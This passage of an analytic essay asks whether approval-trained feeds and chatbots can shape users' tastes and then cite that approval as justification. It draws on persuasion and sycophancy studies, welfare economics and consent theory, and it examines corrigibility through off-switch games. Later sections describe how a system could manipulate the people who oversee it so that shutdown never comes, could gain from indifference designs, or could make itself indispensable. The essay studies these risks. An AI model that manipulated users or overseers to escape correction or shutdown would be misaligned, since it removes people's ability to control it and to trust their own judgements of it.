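Lack of opportunity explains only part of the weak covert effect. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every group's version of the site, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. However, adjusting for people who never heard the argument doubles the estimate to only 0.068. People whose earlier chats suggested the most opportunities to raise basic income heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

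Users' opinions of the chatbot matter more for the reading app than the 1-point change. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, the covert group thought it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so influence lowered approval in this case. Velez and colleagues also gave the opening messages from the covert chats to a chatbot instructed to persuade openly, and scored both sets of replies with a reward model as a stand-in for users' preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training on approval would tend to discourage a chatbot from openly arguing with users about politics.

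Optimizing a system for people's approval could easily encourage it to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was highly biased. Their attitudes changed because of the one-sided facts the agreeable chatbot presented, and they enjoyed talking to it because it validated them.

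The two studies together suggest that an approval-trained system is likely to discover that it can increase its approval by pushing people further in the direction they already lean. The ratings of sycophantic models in earlier studies also suggest this. Pushing people away from their opinions reduces its approval somewhat.

### What is left after weeks or months

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. On attitudes, 2,782 people answered between five and ten months after their conversation:

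| Persuader | Effect at the time | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect was left. The effect on donations had faded further. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Velez and colleagues saw a slower decline over a shorter period. In a side experiment before their main one, a chatbot presented social media favourably to people paid to discuss it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. They didn't follow up the open conversation on basic income, so nobody knows how much of its 21-point effect lasted.

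Fading matters less if people use a system every day, because the system can renew the effect before it disappears. The covert experiment is weak evidence on this point. Its weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, but most people in the covert group heard the argument only a few times in eight weeks, if at all. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats gave the system an opening to make the argument within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those whose chats did so in the last week. This would fit an effect that fades quickly and never accumulates, although people who chatted about the economy that day may have differed in other ways.

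*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing daily use. For three weeks, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. By the end, people were more willing to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those with the sycophantic AI than for those with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, although they spent as much time with other people.

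This may be the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change a standard of judgement as well as an opinion. The participants' friends presumably behaved as before, but participants seem to have judged them against an AI that understood them without effort. In a statistical analysis, the lower satisfaction went with a smaller difference between how well participants felt the AI and other humans understood them, which supports this reading. However, the effects were small, and the researchers measured them while participants were still using the AI. Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, but their mood after each conversation and their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly.

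Shorter studies provide similar but tentative evidence. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people as they asked language models for advice over five days, and found that those with personalized models came to differ in their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

### How much of the premise survives

The argument that an objective can be unfalsifiable assumes that a system can change people enough to make them approve of whatever it keeps providing. No experiment comes close to showing a change that large. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it immediately after a 14-minute conversation with an AI. That shift is large for such a short conversation, but more than half still didn't support the policy, and most of the average effect disappeared within months.

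The weaker premise, that systems can move standards to some extent, holds up to different degrees for ratings, beliefs and lasting preferences.

Strong evidence shows that when people see a predicted rating, they give a rating closer to it. The effect has appeared with films, television and jokes. An operator can avoid it by collecting the rating before showing the prediction.

The evidence for changes in beliefs is also strong when people discuss the subject directly, at least in the short term. In ordinary use the effects are much smaller, and for feeds they depend on the platform and on what people were using before. An influence of 1 point in eight weeks couldn't explain much of a rise in approval from 60% to 80%, but it could explain all of a 1-point rise, and operators often choose between two versions of a product based on differences that small.

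There is little evidence that systems change people's preferences lastingly. The three-week study of sycophantic AI and the accounts people kept following on X both suggest that effects can persist or build up, but neither shows that a system created a preference that lasted without it. This is only weak evidence against lasting changes, because hardly any studies have followed people for long enough to find them.

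The persuasion experiments also instructed their chatbots to persuade. None tested a system that had learned from people's approval which changes in them would raise its score. To test one, researchers would have to record what new users want, then randomly assign them to a model that keeps training on its users' ratings or to one that stays fixed. After a year or more, the researchers would ask again what they want, then take the system away and ask once more some months later. They would also need enough participants to examine subgroups as well as the average. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* warns that averages can hide a group that a system harms, and that searching through subgroups after the results are in can turn up false findings.

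Such a study would be expensive, and people who have never used a feed or a chatbot are getting harder to find. Companies could run much of it by withholding new features from a random group of users for a year, as long as they asked those users what they wanted as well as counting their clicks.

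## Whether approval produced by influence can justify it

Suppose a year-long experiment showed that the reading app had given 200 of its users a lasting taste for celebrity stories. The operator might reply that these users now say yes every evening and mean it, so the app has done them good. That argument needs four premises:

1. The users sincerely approve of what they now get.
2. People are the best judges of whether they are well off.
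3. Their judgement still counts when the app helped to produce it.
4. Their approval shows that they are better off than they would have been without the app.

The evening question supports the first premise, and the second is a common assumption in economics and liberal politics. Sunstein and Paul (2024) give two reasons for treating people's own judgements as final in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*. It may be a way of respecting people, and they may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice made them better off. The other two premises are harder to defend, and economists were debating them long before online feeds existed.

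### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists usually take people's wants as given and judge production by how well it satisfies them. Galbraith (1958), in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*, a selection from *The Affluent Society*, objected that satisfying wants does not justify production if production also creates those wants.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons give a craving every morning for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. Anyone who found him the goods would deserve applause, however odd the craving. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of looking for more goods.

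Galbraith objected to crediting a process with satisfying wants that it had itself produced, not to frivolous or even immoral wants. A process can produce wants passively, when people come to want what their neighbours have, or actively, through advertising. Galbraith called this the dependence effect, and compared economists who ignored it to someone who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running pedestrians over to fill them.

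Galbraith concluded that people may be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. The reading app's 200 users may likewise be no better off, despite their yes answers, if they were content before they cared about celebrities and are content now. Galbraith also made the bolder claim that wants advertising can create are not very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told to eat.

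Friedrich Hayek attacked the bolder claim in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people learn almost all their wants from living among others, with the probable exceptions of food, shelter and sex. But he argued that if only spontaneous wants mattered, literature would be worthless. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately give pupils a taste for literature.

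This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a taste because of where it came from, but it helps the operator less than it seems to. People who defend teaching Jane Austen usually say that the novels are good, or that reading them helps pupils understand other people. They don't argue that the teaching is justified because pupils want more novels afterwards. Pupils whom a school had taught to love slot machines would also want more of them. Created tastes can be valuable, but it doesn't follow that approval shows their value.

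Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. He argued that each producer tries to, but so do its competitors, and the example of other consumers influences people more than any producer does. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

Today's feeds and chatbots are closer to the producers Hayek described, since experiments so far have found only partial and mostly short-lived effects. But a feed that chooses most of what someone reads faces less competition for their attention than a soap brand does. Competition between feeds also protects people less if the feeds all learn from the same kind of approval and so push people in similar directions.

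### Advertising judged by the tastes it creates

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, tested advertising without deciding whether the tastes it creates should count. They judged advertising that changes tastes by the tastes people have afterwards, and counted the advertiser's extra profits as a benefit to society. They found that the market still produces too much advertising, whether the seller is a monopolist or has competitors.

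For example, suppose a publisher with no competitors spends £4 producing each book. One reader buys 10 a year at £14 each, so the publisher earns £100. The publisher then spends £16 on advertising that makes the reader want its books more. It raises the price to £15, the reader buys 11, and the publisher earns £121, or £105 after the advertising.

The campaign is profitable, but £10 of the publisher's gain is a transfer from the reader, who pays £1 more for each of the ten books they would have bought anyway. The campaign adds only one book, the eleventh. If each further book is worth £1 less to the reader than the last, the eleventh is worth £15 by the new tastes and £13 by the old ones. It costs £4 to produce, so the gain is £11 or £9. The advertising cost £16, so the campaign is wasteful by either standard.

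For a small amount of advertising, let p be the price, c the cost of a copy, x the number sold and A the spending on advertising. Then

change in profit = (p − c)Δx + xΔp − ΔA

change in welfare = (p − c)Δx − ΔA = change in profit − xΔp

The buyer values one more copy at roughly its price, by either the old tastes or the new, so for small changes it does not matter which tastes we use as the standard. If advertising raises the price, a seller who keeps advertising until another pound spent on it adds nothing to profit has already advertised too much.

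Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the paper, objected that the analysis fails with more than one consumer, because advertising can change who values the product most. Suppose the campaign also reaches a second reader, who now values a book at £30 and buys a copy that would otherwise have gone to the first reader, to whom it is worth £15. Judged by the new tastes, this adds £15 and turns the campaign's £5 loss into a £10 gain. Judged by the old tastes, it increases the loss, because the second reader hardly wanted the book. With many buyers, whether the campaign counts as a gain or a loss can therefore depend on whether it is judged by the old tastes or the new ones.

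Another objection is that advertising need not change tastes at all. In a theory that appears alongside both papers in the collection *The economics of advertising* (2001), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treat an advertisement as a good that people consume along with the product. If an advertisement makes a pair of shoes more enjoyable to wear, the buyer benefits according to underlying preferences that have not changed.

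The reading app is free, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But its users do give up time, and some of them spent weeks reading stories they didn't yet like. An operator who gets everyone to accept the new tastes as the standard would still have to show that creating them was worth that time. Steedman argues in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* that welfare economics in general should account for the resources spent on shifting preferences.

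### Consent that comes afterwards

Even if the app left people better off, they might object that nobody had asked them. Philosophers have discussed a similar complaint about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) traces the idea of later consent to Gerald Dworkin, who wrote in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later recognize that the restriction was wise.

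*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) turned the suggestion into a theory that bases the justification of coercive interference on actual consent. The thesis *A justification of paternalism* (Carter, 1974) sets out the conditions most clearly. On this account, interference is justified only if the person consents, before or afterwards, or would consent after learning the facts or correcting a mistake in logic. Consent is also sufficient, unless it results from missing information, a logical error or "warping" of the person's preferences.

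Even this theory, which gives later approval much authority, excludes approval that comes from warping. The operator of the reading app would need evidence other than the nightly yes to show that giving people a taste for celebrity stories didn't warp their preferences.

Critics rejected later consent as a justification altogether. Chwang recounts that in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), a reply to Carter, Donald VanDeVeer found it mysterious how consenting today could waive a right that someone still held yesterday. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008), Gunderson adds that consent lets people control what others may do to them, which it can't do if others may act first and ask later. Gunderson borrows Tziporah Kasachkoff's example of a theft, which remains a theft even if the owner later approves of it.

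Chwang answers that most of these problems also affect consent given in advance, and distinguishes later consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad about what happened and still demand compensation for the bag. You consent afterwards when you give up that demand because you don't mind what the prankster did. You don't need to have wanted something in order not to mind it. When a student cited a draft of Chwang's paper before asking permission, Chwang had no wish to be cited but didn't mind.

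On this account, the app's users haven't consented to anything. Someone who says yes to tonight's stories has reported liking them, but may still mind how they came to like them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who enjoyed talking to an AI character more than to 99% of people, but also felt "emotionally hijacked". If the operator had asked only about the conversations, the blogger would presumably have rated them highly.

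The operator could ask users whether they mind that the app changed their tastes, but the app may have influenced their answers too. Chwang considers a similar problem, in which a mad scientist brainwashes people into consenting to whatever was done to them. Chwang's first reply is that the opinion they held before the brainwashing should count for more. This doesn't work for children who grow up in a cult, because they never had an earlier opinion. Ordinary parents also instil the values by which their children later approve of how they were raised.

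Chwang distinguishes the cult from the ordinary family by how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, but pulling a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge doesn't, because the pedestrian can still think about it afterwards and object. Chwang admits leaving the general line between acceptable and unacceptable causes of approval "nebulous".

Approval afterwards may not be necessary. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a pedestrian who condemns the rescue. The rescuer was still right to act if nobody knew at the time that the pedestrian would object, but would be wrong to interfere again.

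### Williams on acceptance and power

Bernard Williams dealt with the same circularity in politics. States often cite their citizens' acceptance as evidence of legitimacy, but people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise" (Williams 2005, *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand*, 2015). Williams therefore held that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, calls this the Critical Theory Principle.

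To apply the test, someone has to work out what people would have thought without the influence. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes the question as whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* has a related test of whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

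The principle only removes a piece of evidence. A government that teaches its citizens to admire its hospitals may still run excellent ones. The citizens' admiration is no longer evidence of that, but survival rates could be. Similarly, the reading app's influence isn't necessarily bad, but the operator needs a reason other than the approval it produced to call it good.

Williams was writing about coercion, and a reading app does not coerce its users, since they can delete it. However, Aytac argues that the principle is really about knowledge, because it depends on whether acceptance would survive reflection. Aytac also argues that it fits awkwardly with Williams's aim of drawing political norms from politics alone. If the principle is about knowledge, it should also apply where there is no coercion, because approval the app has produced is poor evidence about the app whether or not anyone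 forced the user to give it.

It is harder to say how much influence is too much. Citizens of a democracy may accept it partly because they went to its schools, and few people would disregard their acceptance for that reason alone. If Alice learned that her assistant soothed her worries about her diet because soothed users give higher ratings, and this made her angry, her earlier approval would lose much of its force. But this test of reflection can fail. Bob, after hearing exactly how a feed had made him a conspiracy theorist, might thank it for opening his eyes, because the feed has changed the beliefs he would use to reflect on it.

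### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments that try to influence people's choices face a similar problem. A nudge steers people without removing any of their options, for example by enrolling them in a pension plan they are free to leave. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has long defended nudges, says that many of them aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case:

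- People already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it, as when the reading app shows science fans where to find the science.
- People have trouble with self-control and the nudge helps, as when the app reminds users of a time limit they set for themselves.
- People would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards.

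The test works in the first two cases because people had a preference before the nudge. In the third, it may not give a single answer. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example in which an employee called Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and prefers it. In a parallel world, she is enrolled in an expensive plan with better coverage, and prefers that one. Whichever plan is the default, the person who chose it can truthfully report that Mary is satisfied.

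Larger decisions can more deeply change the person judging them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by going through it and also changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test gives no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy with the result either way.

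If most people would come to approve of either option after receiving it, their approval is weak evidence that they are better off than they would have been with the other. Suppose 80% of users would approve of science stories after receiving them for three months, and 82% would approve of celebrity stories after the same period. An operator who sends celebrity stories and finds 82% approval has learned very little about whether science stories would have been better for those users. Even a randomized comparison would show only that two groups whose preferences had been shaped differently were about equally pleased.

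Paul and Sunstein think that other measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, though it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared on one scale. For instance, the operator could look at users' sleep or how much time they have left for friends. But the justification would then rest on those measures instead of on users' approval.

### Four answers and four people

If the judge changes, someone has to decide which judgement to use. The person's earlier standard could decide, or the later one. Another possibility is to accept only changes that both standards favour. Or the verdict could depend on how the change came about. Four people show where these answers differ:

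- **A pupil** finds poetry boring and comes to love it after a year of good teaching.
- **Bob** dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist and is glad once a feed has made him one.
- **A worker** wanted to go to university, could never afford it, and after some years no longer wants to.
- **Derek** wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. Carroll and colleagues adapted this case from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

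| Is the change good? | Pupil | Bob | Worker | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier standard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Later standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement of both | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| How the change came about | Yes | No | Depends why the want faded | Depends how freely he chose |

The earlier standard protects both Bob and Alice, who had tried to bind her assistant in advance. But it would also have kept the pupil from poetry. Carroll and colleagues add the case of Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. And an assistant that held Derek to an ambition he no longer has would keep him permanently unhappy.

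Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related danger. Each simulated user has an assistant that pulls them back towards a lagging estimate of their values. When conditions change, this pull can stop people from adapting. Users rely on an assistant to the extent that its estimate matches their values, so the two can agree closely even when the values they agree on no longer fit the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

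They also cite Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should act on a weighted combination of past, present and expected future values. This is a sensible compromise for someone planning their own life, but the result depends on the weights. In Bob's case, with the same payoffs as before, suppose his natural standard has weight w and the influenced one 1 − w. Exposing him to conspiracy theories then scores higher than leaving him alone when

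−100w + 100(1 − w) > 10w − 100(1 − w)

which comes to w < 0.645. Bob's original standard would need almost two thirds of the weight to keep him from being converted. When an outside system does the planning, it can also choose which future Bob gets a share of the weight.

The later standard gives the right answer about the pupil and spares Derek from having to go on writing poems. But any conversion that succeeds also meets it, and so does the worker's loss of ambition. The worker's case needs more care because people adapt to hardship in different ways. The worker may have found something else worth doing, or may have stopped wanting a degree because wanting it was painful. Offering a free place would help to tell these apart. If the worker takes it eagerly, the old wish was probably still there. If not, either explanation could still be true.

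Later approval can be good evidence about how someone's life is going now without justifying whoever changed it. Someone who loses their hearing may learn to sign, make new friends and have a good life, and outsiders who insist that they must be worse off than they say are often wrong. But that good life would not justify anyone who had deafened them on purpose. The operator's argument conflates whether the person's life is going well with whether the operator was justified in changing it.

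Requiring both standards to agree is the most cautious answer. It allows a language app to teach Spanish to someone who wanted to learn it and is glad to have done so. But it doesn't settle the cases of any of the four people in the table, which are the ones where people need guidance. A gradual change can also get around it. A reader who would refuse to give up science for celebrity gossip might accept profiles of scientists, then profiles of famous scientists, then interviews with famous people in general. The reader could approve of each step both before and after taking it, and still end up reading things they would have refused at the start.

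The pupil and Bob both disliked something at first and came to approve of it. Their cases differ only in the history of that change. A formal model that leaves out the history can't be used to distinguish such cases, as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob and Diana.

Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's (2024) work on which influence is legitimate. Ammann bases legitimacy on self-determination, so a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that the person can still decide how their values develop. A pupil who learns to read poems closely can also use that skill to decide that a favourite poem is bad. A feed that led Bob to distrust every other source would have taken away his means of changing his mind again.

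This answer doesn't fit education well, though it seems suited to it. Small children can't weigh the reasons for learning to read, and good teachers rely on praise, repetition and their own enthusiasm as well as argument. Some indoctrination also works through reasons. The agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme by giving them one-sided facts, which people presumably then thought about. Those chatbots would pass a test that required only that people use their reason, so the test would also have to require that people had a fair chance of hearing the other side.

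A fair process doesn't guarantee a good result. An honest article about a reader's favourite charity might persuade them that it wastes most of its money, leaving them better informed but less happy. But a fair process does make later approval more informative, because the person could have ended up disapproving. If an app's training selects for whatever changes in users make them approve, we can expect their approval whether or not those changes were good for them.

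## Why correction from outside can fail

Even if users' approval can't justify what the reading app has done to them, somebody might notice a problem and get the app changed. A user could complain, an auditor could investigate, or the operator could start again with a new model. The app's influence can defeat each of these corrections, though under different assumptions.

### Four obstacles to correction

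The people best placed to object are often among those the system has influenced. Suppose the app starts sending everyone celebrity stories, 400 of its 1,000 users dislike this, and the operator reverses any change that more than 300 users complain about. If 120 of the 400 come to enjoy the stories before the operator counts the complaints, only 280 people complain and the change stays. This requires tastes to change faster than complaints arrive. They didn't in April 2025, when users' feedback helped OpenAI see within two days that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

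An objection may also reach the system only as a low score. The score doesn't specify a remedy, so training favours anything that reduces the number of low scores, whether that is better articles, a change in users' tastes or the departure of the users who object. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme example. Programmers tell a system to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing their own dissatisfaction. The system would have an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. This obstacle disappears if someone reads the complaints and can change the objective.

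An auditor who has never used the app may still have only its users' answers to examine. Five auditors who analyse the same answers will probably agree, but their agreement adds no evidence. For that, they would need records of users' earlier tastes or a comparison group.

Replacing the model may not help either. Suppose the app has raised the share of users who prefer celebrity stories from 20% to 50%. The operator deletes the model, asks all the users what they want, and trains a new model on their replies. The new model learns the 50% figure, although nothing remains of the old code or data. This assumes that acquired tastes outlast the break between the two models. Most of the effects that experimenters have followed up did fade considerably. If the tastes fade within a month, the operator can switch the app off for two months before asking users what they want.

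Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. For example, the operator could invite complaints from people who have never used the app, but if training still counts those complaints as low scores, it will favour whatever makes them stop.

### The off-switch game

The simplest correction is to switch a system off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot's objective is to maximize the value of the outcome to a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that person values. The robot moves first. It can take an action worth U_a to the person without consulting them, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either allows the action or presses the switch.

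Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and only the person knows which:

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10, because the person allows it | 0, because the person presses the switch | 5 |

Deferring to the person is best because their decision depends on information the robot lacks. If the switch were flipped at random, the expected result of waiting would be an average of the results of acting and shutting down, so it would be no better than the better option.

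Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer, Δ, as the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative. For a person who always chooses correctly,

Δ = min { P(U_a > 0) × E[U_a | U_a > 0], P(U_a < 0) × E[−U_a | U_a < 0] }

The first term is the gain from deferring instead of shutting down, and the second is the gain from deferring instead of acting at once. Both are 5 in this example. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the result could be either good or bad.

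The robot has less incentive to defer when it is confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 8 on average, and deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is worth 9. But if the person chooses wrongly one time in five, deferring is worth only 7, so the robot does better by not asking. Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less certain, but a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is of little use.

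A person who never makes mistakes may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two versions of the person's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which version the computer runs. Code for the old version is worth 3 on an old system and −1 on a new one, while code for the new version is worth 5 on a new system and −5 on an old one.

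If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes on a new system and no on an old one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement for both therefore bypasses the switch half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows. When the person doesn't know everything the assistant knows, giving them more information can make the best policy defer less.

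Programming errors can also remove a system's incentive to follow a shutdown command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases in which the error is in the set of reward functions the system considers.

### A switch that nobody presses

In the off-switch game, the robot can be wrong about U_a but can't change it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having "Nature", which is neither player, choose the value.

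Suppose we add an option that the original game lacks and let the robot change the value, using invented numbers for illustration. The robot gives up 1 point to make the person approve of the action and score it +10, whatever they thought of it before, and then defers. The switch still works and the person is free to press it, but doesn't. This option is worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 5 for deferring without influence.

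The theorem remains true, but the new option breaks its assumption that the person's values are settled before the robot moves and don't depend on what it does. The person would now give permission in either case, so their permission no longer shows anything about what the action was originally worth to them.

The result also depends on which standard supplies the score:

| Robot's choice | Scored by the person's standard when they decide | Scored by the original standard |
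|---|---|---|
| Defer | 5 | 5 |
| Influence the person, then defer | 9 | −1 |

By the original standard, the action is still equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. Because it now always goes ahead, it averages 0 before subtracting the cost of 1. Scoring the robot by that standard would restore the incentive to defer honestly, but it would also bind the robot to the original standard when the person might have good reasons to change it.

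With these payoffs, influence scores higher than honest deference at any cost below 5. It doesn't have to be reliable either. If it works with probability q, and the person otherwise decides as before, its expected score at a cost of 1 is 10q + 5(1 − q) − 1, which is more than 5 when q is above 0.2. The influence assumed here is far more powerful than anything experimenters have tested.

### Obedience without manipulation

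Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems. The robot that gives up 1 for approval lets the person switch it off, but it violates the rule against manipulation. Soares and colleagues wrote about programmers, but the rule would also have to protect users where they supply the score and can demand changes.

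One proposal is to make the system indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Let U_N be its normal objective and U_S an objective that rewards shutting down. The system receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does. For each first action the system might take,

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

This compensation makes the expected score the same with or without a press, so the system has no reason to give up anything to change the probability of a press.

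A system may have other reasons to manipulate people, however. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a case in which manipulation directly earns the system extra reward and sometimes also stops a person who would prefer a shutdown from asking for one. An indifferent system manipulates the person for the extra reward and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. On average, the person ends up worse off than if the system had shut down. Similarly, an indifferent reading app could raise its nightly score by giving users a taste for celebrity stories, and its objective would not penalize it if fewer of them then wanted to switch it off.

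Indifference can even create a reason to manipulate. An indifferent system rates each first action by its average result in the cases where the button is not pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the system for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss has an expected score of 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails has an expected score of 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads. For the same reason, if programmers tend to press the button after results the system rates highly, it could gain by changing that tendency. An operator who shut the reading app down whenever approval rose suspiciously fast would have such a tendency.

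Soares and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for manipulation doesn't solve this, because the system would still benefit from any influence the penalty's definition missed. They favor building systems that never have an incentive to manipulate people, but they had no design that achieved this.

Carey and Everitt propose a stricter standard than obedience alone. The system must obey, and it must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue would be worse for them. The system must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down does not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of welfare. Without this last condition, it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions leaves the person at or above that neutral level on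 average.

But vigilance depends on what is good for the person, so someone has to decide which of the person's standards counts. Bob is perfectly vigilant by his later standard when he lets the conspiracy feed run. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that their conditions allow a system to change people's moods or preferences if leaving it on is still better for them overall. For example, the system might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

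### Outsiders, rivals, departures and physical facts

People outside a system's influence can judge it by their own standards. A friend may notice that someone has stopped talking about science, and a journalist can compare today's articles with last year's. But an operator who counts only users' answers can ignore both, and users may resent hearing that their tastes aren't their own. Outsiders also become rarer as a system spreads. If 95% of people use an app, the other 5% probably differ from them in other ways too.

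A rival app has a commercial reason to show users what they are missing, but users will judge it by the tastes the first app gave them. Someone who has come to love celebrity stories may try a science app for a day, find it dull and go back, even if they would have preferred the science app a year earlier. Rivals offer more protection to people who use several apps from the start.

People can leave without anyone's permission, and leaving ends the exposure, but they have to want to leave. Even those who do may find it hard. A user whose friends and saved articles are all in one app could reasonably stay while wishing they had never joined. Carey and Everitt included caution in their standard because of this kind of dependence.

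Physical facts are the strongest of these checks where they apply. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that a system has no incentive to manipulate the event that triggers a correction if it can't do so. Suppose an outside body measured how long the reading app's users slept, and switched the app off if the average fell below seven hours. Users' approval couldn't prevent the shutdown, and the app would score better by leaving them enough time to sleep. But this rule protects only what somebody thought to measure. A user who lost interest in science and took up celebrity gossip might sleep just as well as before.

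### How far ahead users need to look

Users can also correct a system themselves by rejecting things they would enjoy now to get better recommendations later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users' reflective side decides what to start on, but their impulsive side determines how long they stay. The system recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

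In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the listener on the app longer, so the system favours them. The listener can refuse them to send the system a signal, but this means giving up some enjoyment.

Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. If the listener always accepts the singer's songs, each step is worth 8. If the listener refuses the first one, that step is worth 0, but the system switches to calm songs and each later step is worth 10. Let γ be how much the next step counts relative to the current one. Refusing is better if

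10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ), which means γ > 0.8

Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon of 1 / (1 − γ), so the listener has to look more than 5 steps ahead. In general, if the better item is worth r_b and the tempting one r_a, the horizon has to be longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

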